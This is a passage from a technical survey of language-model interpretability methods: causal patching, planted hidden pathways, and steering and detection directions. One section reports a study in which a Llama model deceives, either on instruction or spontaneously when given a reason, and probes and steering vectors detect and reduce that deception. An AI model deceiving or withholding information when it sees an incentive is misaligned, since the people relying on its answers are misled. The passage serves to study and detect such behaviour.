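| Both limits | 85% | 86% |
| Middle of the range | 85% | 70% |
| Range as one variable | 85% | 72% |
| Lower limit, new price range | 95% | 95% |
| Both limits, irrelevant text added | 84% | 83% |
| Both limits, "True" and "False" as answers | 84% | 83% |

For the new price range, they trained on prompts with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 and tested on prompts with $2.51 and $5.51. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best over many layers and tokens. But a random rotation scored only about 50% for the limit checks, and the pattern of scores across layers and tokens stayed much the same when the prompts changed.

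The same search on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B model with random weights gave IIAs from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. The best result was hardly better than the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score. The IIA fell to 0% on all the changed prompts, and also when Wu and colleagues applied the subspace to a second random model.

A score of 0% is well below guessing, so the patched model had stopped producing the expected words. On the original prompts, the search had found a way to make the model with random weights output "yes" or "no", but not to choose between them. The search could make it output "dog" and "give" just as well. Alpaca answers "yes" or "no" even without a patch, which explains part of its advantage on the changed prompts. Its scores of 83% to 95% are still far above what a random choice between the two words would give.

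On 1,000 examples that Alpaca gets wrong, the highest IIA was 71%. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these examples and narrowly misses the right answer. The results from random Pythia models suggest that the learned patch itself may supply some of the missing answer.

### Checking that other attributes stay the same

If a patch that changes the continent a model assigns to Paris also changes the language spoken there, the patched subspace contains more than the continent. DAS normally trains a subspace only on the target answer, which inflates its effect and does not train it to leave other answers unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests for these side effects, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

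For example, a researcher patches the supposed continent subspace from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". With the same patch, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *Cause* score is the share of patches that change the target attribute to the source's value. The *Iso* score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

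Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A patch that does nothing has an Iso of 100% and a Cause of about 0%, so it scores about 50%. Huang and colleagues tested methods on Llama 2 7B in two ways, holding out either entities or prompt wordings:

| What they patched | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
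| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty for changing the other attributes, did best, but on new entities it scored only about 10 points higher than doing nothing. It also did worse on new entities than on new wordings, so a test on new wordings alone would have overstated how general its subspaces were.

Five supervised methods all had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, which suggests that the model itself stores each pair together. Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent.

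Subspaces from multi-task DAS also had low Cause scores on unseen entities in early layers, possibly because the model has identified the name by then but has not yet retrieved facts about it. The search would then have to learn the facts one city at a time, much as the flexible map seems to have fitted the random Pythia model one name at a time. For the country attribute, Cause became fairly high by layer 8, and Iso rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16.

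### Finding the inputs on which a result holds

An interchange intervention accuracy of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong on some inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by patching every pair of inputs in both directions. They link two inputs if both patches give the predicted answer, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to the group.

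They tried this on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to compute "(P and Q) or R". At one location, a subspace for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The method divided the inputs by whether "P and Q" is false or true. When it is false, the answer equals R, so a subspace that carried only R would appear to carry the answer on those inputs.

If P, Q and R are independent and each is true half the time, the expected IIA under this explanation is 81%, close to the observed 78%. Patching R alone gives the wrong prediction only if R is false in the source and "P and Q" differs between source and base, which has probability 0.5 × (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.19.

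High scores within a group can also be trivial. In the second group the answer is always "true", so a patch that did nothing would have a perfect IIA. The same problem affects an experiment with the *RAVEL* data on Llama 3.1 8B. A multi-task DAS subspace for language had a held-out IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% both among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Patching the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the answer as "English", so the 98% is not evidence that the subspace represents language. Li and colleagues conclude that it does not represent language in general.

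A third experiment is more convincing because the patches had to change the answer. Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. Li and colleagues tested whether the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position. Patching whole states at layer 15 worked for the first three positions and the last, but not reliably for those in between. On new inputs, a classifier given only the position selected a group of inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected a group with 98%. The hypothesis therefore seems right for part of the task, and the classifier can identify that part in advance.

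### Stating what a score averages over

An IIA is an average, so it depends on which inputs and which patches a researcher samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes declaring both distributions before calculating a score and a margin of error. The target is

θ = the average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

where D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for input X under intervention I.

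Changing Π alone can reverse a conclusion. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test the result, Asiaee swapped each retained unit's value between two images with probability p and compared the compressed network's answer with the original's. With the best compression method, the two agreed 99.0% of the time when p was 0.1, but only 68.9% when p was 0.5. The compressed network is therefore faithful to the original only at the lower swap probability.

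The 4.3-point margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality for 1,000 tests holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin. Asiaee's simplest method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 tests to 9.5 points. Another method, which accounts for how much the scores vary, needed 64 tests instead of 1,141 to establish that the best compressed network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time under the milder swaps.

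Researchers may also want to look for failures, which would normally bias the average. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results, so if a researcher tests one kind of patch twice as often as Π specifies, each of those results counts half as much.

These methods make the estimate more reliable but, as Asiaee acknowledges, don't show that the score measures the mechanism. For the random Pythia model, they could certify a nearly perfect IIA if D contained only familiar names, even though the same model and map would fail if D contained new ones.

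## Models with a known wrong route built in

We can tell that a patch takes the wrong route through the three-unit network because we know every weight and can do the sum by hand. Nobody can do this for a pretrained language model, so researchers have no known cases on which to check a test for wrong-route successes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, create such cases by building wrong routes into pretrained models. They add pathways that stay inactive on every prompt in their benchmark, intervene on the model, and then switch the pathways off to see whether the model's answer depended on them.

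### Planting a pathway

The models are GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, a model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with *is* or *are*. In the gender task, it continues phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with *he* or *she*. Each intervention changes the residual stream at either the subject or the last token. It succeeds if the model switches to the other answer.

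The planted units read the input of a feed-forward layer two or four layers further on. Each unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is that layer's input at the last token, u is a direction of length one and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen set b above the largest value that u·x takes on any benchmark prompt, by 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose u·x has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 3 on the benchmark, and b is 3.5. The unit then outputs 0 on every prompt. If a patch pushes u·x up to 4.5, the unit outputs 1. Liu and Chen scale its effect so that an excess of one standard deviation shifts the log-odds between the two answers by about 3, which multiplies the odds by 20.

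Each altered model has 24 of these units. Half of them read directions along which natural inputs vary a lot, so a patch can activate them by exaggerating an ordinary difference. The other half read directions along which natural inputs hardly vary, like the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described. There are four families of pathway, which differ in how the units influence the answer:

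- *Silent.* The units are new neurons that write to the model's output themselves.
- *Hijack.* Each unit drives one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- *Distributed.* Each unit spreads the same drive over 64 such neurons.
- *In-range.* The drive is ten times stronger and covers 128 neurons, but Liu and Chen clip each neuron so that it never leaves its normal range. Only the combination of values is abnormal.

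The first three families are *visible*, because they push individual neurons outside their normal range.

Liu and Chen checked that the planted units change no decision on the benchmark prompts. Other text might activate these units, so the check establishes only that the model doesn't use these routes on this benchmark.

They then label every intervention by running it with the pathways on and off. Let m be the log-odds of the answer the model gives after the intervention, and let m_off be the log-odds of that same answer with the pathways off. The intervention is *pathway-dominated* if m − m_off is more than half of m. It is a *wrong-mechanism success* if it produced the intended answer and m_off is negative, meaning that switching the pathways off reverses the decision. If an intervention produces the intended answer with m = 3 and m_off = 1, the pathways supplied two-thirds of the margin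 but the answer stands without them, so only the first label applies. If m_off is −1 instead, both labels apply.

The experiments cover 928 configurations (combinations of model, task, location, pathway family and random seed) and 1,405,500 interventions. The interventions include whole-state patches, differences of means at various strengths, and several kinds of DAS direction.

### Distance from natural activations

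An obvious way to look for wrong-route successes is to measure how far the patched state lies from the states that natural inputs produce. Liu and Chen tried several such distances, including the distance to the nearest natural state, and scored each by its AUROC for picking out wrong-route successes among all successful interventions.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and pathway family, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, the AUROC was never above 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the model's decision after a small, ordinary-looking change to its state, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger one. If so, the reversed ranking partly reflects how sensitive they made the planted pathways, and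 a natural pathway might need a larger change. The result still shows that being close to natural states doesn't guarantee that the model used the right route.

The same distance looks more useful when successes and failures are pooled. Across all interventions on the gender task, it identified pathway-dominated cases with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.80. But a researcher who wants to know what a successful patch means looks only at successes, and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well the distance works on those.

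Distance measures also fail to separate harmful from harmless divergence. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set a threshold for each distance measure that caught 90% of the interventions that relied on a planted pathway. Those thresholds also flagged 93% to 100% of the changes that had no effect on later computation.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, looks at the layers after the intervention. Suppose a patch makes the model answer "she". The test has four steps:

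1. Run the model on natural prompts that it completes with "she". For each feed-forward neuron in the later layers, record the range of its values at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the patch and record m, the log-odds of "she" over "he".
3. Apply the patch again, but clamp every one of those neurons to its recorded range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the one before.
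4. Record the new log-odds of "she" over "he", m_clamped, and calculate

HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / (median size of the log-odds on natural prompts)

If natural prompts typically give log-odds of 2, and clamping lowers the patched run's log-odds from 3 to −1, the score is 4/2 = 2. This means that neurons outside their normal range contributed twice the typical log-odds to the patch's effect. If clamping changes nothing, the score is 0. The test can be run without knowing where the planted pathways are.

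For the silent family, though, the test nearly restates the label. A silent unit is 0 on every natural prompt, so its recorded range is 0 to 0 and clamping it switches it off. If the clamps affected nothing else, m_clamped would equal m_off, the number that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat this family as a sanity check, and warn that all three visible families suit the test by design.

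The table gives AUROCs for wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task, with the range across the four models:

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

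On the agreement task, clamping scored 0.88 to 1.00 for the visible families, so its overall range for them is 0.82 to 1.00.

One reason the silent family doesn't score close to 1 on the gender task is that the score measures how much of the margin disappears, while the label depends on whether the answer changes. A patch whose log-odds fall from 10 to 2 keeps its answer, but the test ranks it as more suspicious than one whose log-odds fall from 1 to −1, which changes its answer, because the first drop is larger. Checking whether the clamped model still gives the same answer would be closer to what a researcher wants to know.

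A stricter version of the test clamps only neurons that are almost always inactive on natural prompts. It scored 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed families, because the wrong routes in those families work through neurons that the model uses regularly. Searching only for dormant neurons would therefore miss many wrong routes.

Clamping doesn't block in-range pathways because it limits each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1, but their values always add up to 1 on natural prompts. A patch that sets both to 1 creates a combination that never occurs on those prompts, yet clamping doesn't change it because each value is within its range. Projecting the pair onto the line of natural combinations would change it to (0.5, 0.5). The method in the last column of the table applies this idea before clamping, projecting each layer's activation onto a flat surface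 fitted to the 30 most similar natural activations that lead to the same answer.

Projection raised the in-range AUROC to 0.85 on Pythia-1.4B and 0.73 on Pythia-6.9B, but left it at 0.57 on GPT-2 and 0.48 on Qwen. On Qwen's gender task, no method Liu and Chen tried was reliably better than chance. Because the surface comes from natural runs with the same answer, projection may also add support for that answer and so hide some of the loss.

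Scores for a single configuration are unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many configurations are more trustworthy. They ran each of the three larger models with three seeds, and the methods ranked in the same order for visible pathways every time.

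### Which route DAS finds

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions on the altered models. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes were pathway-dominated when visible pathways were present.

These percentages depend on how easy the planted route is to use compared with the natural one. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, at most 7% of GPT-2's DAS successes were pathway-dominated, although the share reached 47% to 76% in Qwen. On the gender task, the share was 6% to 25% for in-range pathways. The experiment shows that DAS will use an easy wrong route if there is one, but because Liu and Chen chose how strongly the planted units act, it can't show how often ordinary models contain such a route.

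*Restricted DAS* is a variant designed to make the natural route harder to use. It cannot use the direction that DAS found in the unaltered model or the 32 principal components along which the activations vary most. If the natural signal lies entirely within these excluded directions, any success must come from somewhere else. On the gender task with visible pathways, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

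On the agreement task in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of restricted DAS's successes were pathway-dominated. The natural signal for grammatical number evidently extends beyond the excluded directions, so restricted DAS's success does not by itself show that a wrong route exists.

A change to the training objective can steer DAS away from the planted routes. Grant and colleagues had penalised the distance between the patched state and natural states, but Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activations in the later layers. In GPT-2 on the gender task, this cut the pathway-dominated share of successes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty had much less effect on restricted DAS, whose remaining successes were still 92% to 100% pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen tried the penalty only on GPT-2. They could test it only against the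 visible pathways, because unrestricted DAS did not use the in-range ones in that experiment even without the penalty.

### Looking for wrong routes in unmodified models

Wu and colleagues had argued that the evidence for such wrong routes in real language models was weak. Liu and Chen looked for these routes by applying the clamping test to the same four models with no wrong route planted. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if its score was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

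For whole-state patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. In Qwen, none were. (Interventions on Qwen's gender task rarely succeeded, so that figure rests on only 1,053 successes.)

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. The table shows the results when Liu and Chen excluded only one principal component along with the ordinary DAS direction. The names task is the one Makelov and colleagues used with GPT-2.

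| Model | Task | Average success rate | Suspicious successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 30.4% | 0 of 780 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 32.7% | 0 of 841 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Names | 23.8% | 0 of 611 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 2.8% | 10 of 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 6.0% | 49 of 154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names | 8.0% | 0 of 206 |

About 30% of Qwen's successes on the agreement task were candidates for a wrong route. All the candidates came from patches at the last token. At that position, whole-state patches produced no candidates, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among its 808 successes. None of the candidates scored above 1 on the strict version of the test, so they involve neurons that the model normally uses, but pushed outside their usual range.

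Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there are no planted units to switch off. Some are doubtful because the candidates had larger margins than whole-state patches at the same place, and a large margin can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer. If a typical margin is 2 and clamping reduces a patch's log-odds from 10 to 7, the score is 1.5, although the model still strongly prefers the same answer. The normal ranges also come from the benchmark's sentence patterns, so a value outside them might be ordinary in other text.

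Later layers may also react to the clamping. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this compensation is imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it comes from components that already counteract one another in the intact model. Either way, the margin lost after clamping may differ from what the out-of-range neurons contributed. Liu and Chen warn that the test could overstate how much a patch depends on these neurons, but it would understate this dependence if later layers restored part of the lost margin.

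Finding almost no suspicious cases elsewhere is informative only if the test would have caught them. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted routes. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible routes, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The zeros for Pythia-6.9B are therefore good evidence against routes that resemble the visible families, but almost no evidence about in-range routes. In the altered version of that model, the threshold caught 1 of 1,182 in-range cases, so even if all 2,232 successes in the table had used such a route, we would expect it to flag only about two.

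The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, but a patch can act through attention instead. At the 4,300 locations where Tanyel and Ayvaz detected an effect from DAS but none from whole-state patching, holding attention fixed removed 75% of the total DAS effect. A patch that redirects attention can leave every later neuron within its normal range, so clamping would not detect it.

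Finally, Liu and Chen intervened only in the residual stream. The misleading direction in GPT-2 was inside a feed-forward layer, where Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore reassuring about patches to the residual stream, but they don't show how common wrong routes are in feed-forward layers.

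## Whether a direction carries over when used to steer or to predict

A steering vector, unlike a patch, stays the same for every new input, so steering can test whether a direction still works on kinds of input that were not used to find it. Prediction is a similar test, in which the researcher finds a variable inside the model on familiar inputs, then uses it to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar ones.

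### Choosing a vector for its effect or for its consistency

A language model given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for vectors that represent relations like "antonym" in such prompts. They wrote prompts for seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They then built two kinds of vector, each by summing the outputs of a few attention heads.

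For a *function vector*, they chose attention heads by their effect on the answer. They stored each head's average output on intact prompts, then ran the model on scrambled prompts such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They replaced one head's output at a time with its stored average and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, "dirty". They built the function vector from the heads with the largest average effect.

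For a *concept vector*, they chose heads by consistency, without intervening. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were on every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, even when their formats differed.

The two methods selected different heads, and no head ranked in the top five for both methods in any of four Llama and Qwen models. The function vectors also depended heavily on format. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with one another, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors.

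To compare them at steering, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of one relation with examples of English–French translation. Given the query "salty" after a mixture of antonyms and translations, the large Llama model preferred to translate. It gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
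|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly carried a tendency to start answers with a bracket. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

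Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for both kinds of vector using the same formats that they compared in the steering tests. The comparison is therefore fair, but it doesn't show how well a concept vector would steer in a format that wasn't used to choose its heads.

Concept vectors also had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one that the prompt already indicates. When they patched heads between formats, they again found the function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. So the concept vector, though more consistent, apparently doesn't normally drive the answer. It may identify the relation for other heads to use, or it may be a backup.

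### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Even when the format stays the same, steering can work well on average and still fail in many cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's attitudes and behaviour. One dataset has questions about short-sightedness, such as whether to take $10 now or $100 in a week. To get the steering vector, Braun ran the model on each question with each answer filled in, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged 250 of these differences.

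On new questions from the same datasets, adding the vector lowered the odds of the intended answer about a third of the time. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of a dataset's training activations predicted how well its steering vector would work. The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine between each question's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. If two questions give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their mean is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. Steering along (1, 0) then misses most of what changes in either question. The second is how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector, relative to their scatter. Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering pushed the wrong way.

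Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, for example with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.07 to 0.86, but none was clearly better, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun takes this as a sign that no single direction approximates some behaviours well, in which case better prompts won't help much. The evidence comes from one fairly old model.

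Braun fitted linear classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and measured how well they separated the two answers on the same activations. The classifiers could separate the answers even in the datasets where steering worked badly. But with so many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

Steering across contexts is even harder. Braun reports that Tan and co-workers found that steering vectors have smaller effects when the prompt contains extra instructions for or against the behaviour. The vectors carried over best when the model already tended to behave in the intended way.

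### Detecting a concept without controlling it

A direction can be excellent for detection and useless for steering, or the reverse. Imagine an activation with two coordinates, where the model's answer depends only on the first:

- On the first coordinate, the class means differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each class is 4. Its AUROC is 0.57.
- On the second, the means differ by 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Its AUROC is above 0.99.

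Adding 5 to the first coordinate changes the answer a lot, but adding 5 to the second doesn't change it. Fisher's discriminant weights the first and second coordinates 1 to 128, so it detects the class almost perfectly but barely changes the answer when used to steer. The difference of means weights them 1 to 2. It detects the class less well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but steering with a vector of the same length changes the answer over 50 times as much.

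Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in all six of their combinations of model and concept. They compared directions ranging from Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means, and the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. When they transferred directions from one model to another, detection usually degraded less than steering, although the maps they used between models may explain part of the loss.

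In a more extreme case, steering along a direction that was a perfect detector had the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues think this direction partly captures differences in how the prompts are built. If so, its failure to steer is weak evidence about how the model uses its knowledge that a place is unfamiliar.

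They also report a cosine of only 0.12 between another detection direction and one that produces refusals. Both directions came from short, hand-picked lists of words, so the exact figure depends on those lists. Galeone and colleagues found that such cosines do not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. How well the concept can be read through the model's output layer is a more useful predictor. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), this measure correlated with steering strength at 0.72 to 0.87 across 24 concepts. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate would score higher on this measure than the second.

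In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that the best place to detect deception differs from the best place to find a steering vector for it. Luikham instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive in half of the experiment and only gave it a reason to deceive in the other half. Luikham calls deception in the second case *spontaneous*.

Probes applied to the model's response transferred fairly well between spontaneous and instructed deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98.0% accurate on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89.3% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. But at the last token of the prompt, just before the response, a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53.0% accurate, where chance is 50%.

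Directions from that same token nevertheless steered best. An AI judge scored how much the model left out, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average on spontaneous prompts was 49.7. Subtracting the direction found on spontaneous prompts lowered it to 14.0, and adding the direction raised it to 87.8. The direction found on instructed prompts also worked, lowering the average to 17.4 when subtracted and raising it to 75.5 when added.

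The probing and steering results aren't quite comparable. The probe results come from layer 35, while the steering directions come from layers 19 to 32 and Luikham added them at every token. A probe on the last prompt token also has to predict a choice that the model may not have made yet. In scenarios where the model had made something up, steering with random directions as a control made 35% of the responses honest. The two fabrication directions made 86% and 97% honest, so most of their effect is specific to those directions.

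### Separating the shared part of a direction from the rest

If a concept looks somewhat different in each context, forcing one direction on all of them may lose information. Fitting a direction to each context separately gives nothing to use in a new one. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, propose a method, CARE, that learns both at once. For an activation h from context z, the score is

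w₀·h + r_z·h + b

where w₀ is a direction that all contexts share, r_z is a direction for context z, and b is a constant. The two directions have length one and are perpendicular. Training rewards accurate scores within each context and can also reward r_z for predicting the label by itself. An optional penalty discourages w₀ from working better in some contexts than in others. A user can apply w₀ alone, or add r_z if the context is known.

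For grammatical number, the contexts were simple phrases ("The grandfather") and phrases with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). For harmful requests, they were direct requests and ones disguised by role-play or similar tricks. In training, the context agreed with the label in 95% of examples. Karlekar and colleagues then varied that rate in the test data. The table shows the percentage of examples classified correctly:

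| Task and model | Direction | 95% agreement | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
| | CARE, shared part | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| | CARE, both parts | 99.7 | 92.0 | 85.9 |
| Harm, Gemma 2B | Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| | Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| | CARE, shared part | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
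| | CARE, both parts | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 |

In GPT-2, the difference of means did about as well as a detector of relative clauses would. The shared part of CARE carried over much better in both tasks. Adding the context-specific part made the result on Gemma far worse when the correlation reversed, probably because that part had learned to predict the label from the context.

The shared part also did better on a new dataset of harmful and harmless requests, with an accuracy of 79.7% against 66.5% for the best alternative. These results don't show whether users need a new method, because none of the baselines in the main comparison simply reweights the training data so that all four combinations of label and context count equally. Reweighting needs the same labels as CARE, and balanced training removed most of the dependence on confounds in Klein's experiments.

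The directions ranked differently when used for steering. Karlekar and colleagues intervened to make GPT-2 prefer the wrong verb, then divided the probability of the original verb by that of the opposite one, so a ratio below 1 means that the intervention worked. With 5% agreement, the ratio was 0.31 for the difference of means, 3.71 for CARE with both parts and 11.2 for the shared part alone. Only the difference of means worked, although it had classified just 6% of subjects correctly.

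A direction that mostly tracks relative clauses can still have a component for grammatical number. If the verb's form depends on number and not on the clause, the clause component does no harm in steering, although it ruins the direction as a detector of number. Across all 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, a version of CARE was the best classifier in 28 and the best at steering in 19. The difference of means steered best in the other 11.

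### Predicting when a model will be right

Besides steering a model, a direction can help predict what it will do without steering. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used variables found by DAS to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer correctly.

On the names task, their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, predicts whether the model has answered a new sentence correctly. The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the right name came first or second. Suppose the model answers a new sentence with the name that came first. The researchers patch the position variable from that sentence into several familiar sentences that the model gets right. If the patched runs also give the name that came first, the model has evidently computed the position in its usual way, and the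 method predicts a correct answer. Otherwise, it predicts a mistake.

One baseline was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own answer. Another was a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues tuned everything on familiar prompts and tested it on altered ones, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten alterations, using the best of four versions of the confidence baseline:

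| Task | Alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price range | Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Facts from *RAVEL* | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions (UnlearnHP) | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

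Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten alterations. It did best on the names task, where researchers know the algorithm well. On the price and instruction tasks, its success depended on a rule for extracting the answer from the model's text. A version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.624 and 0.655, no better than confidence.

The methods in the table also differ in which part of the activation they use. Comparing two probes of the same kind, one that reads the causal variable and one that reads the last prompt token, shows how much the causal variable itself contributes. Over the ten alterations, the first averages 0.78 and the second 0.71. The difference comes from the names, price and *RAVEL* tasks. On the other two tasks, where researchers only partly understand the mechanism, the probes score almost the same.

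Counterfactual simulation can also label a wrong answer correct if the researchers infer the expected position from the model's answer, as they do in one version. For example, if the model wrongly stores "second" and answers with the second name, the expected position will also be "second", and the patched runs will match it.

On familiar inputs, subspaces with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables in these subspaces easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

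### Predicting a rule from a pattern that works against it

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a counterexample. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. The training strings satisfied both or neither of two rules:

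- *Equal count.* The string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- *Nesting.* The counts are equal, and at no point do the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones.

"(())" satisfies both rules, while "())(" satisfies only the first. A model can classify the training data perfectly with either rule, so the researchers used strings like "())(" to find out which rule it had learned.

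They then looked for signs of the nesting rule in how the models processed strings like those in training. A *violation* is a position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the third symbol in "())(". Some attention heads consistently gave violations either more or less attention than other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, so depth alone doesn't explain it.

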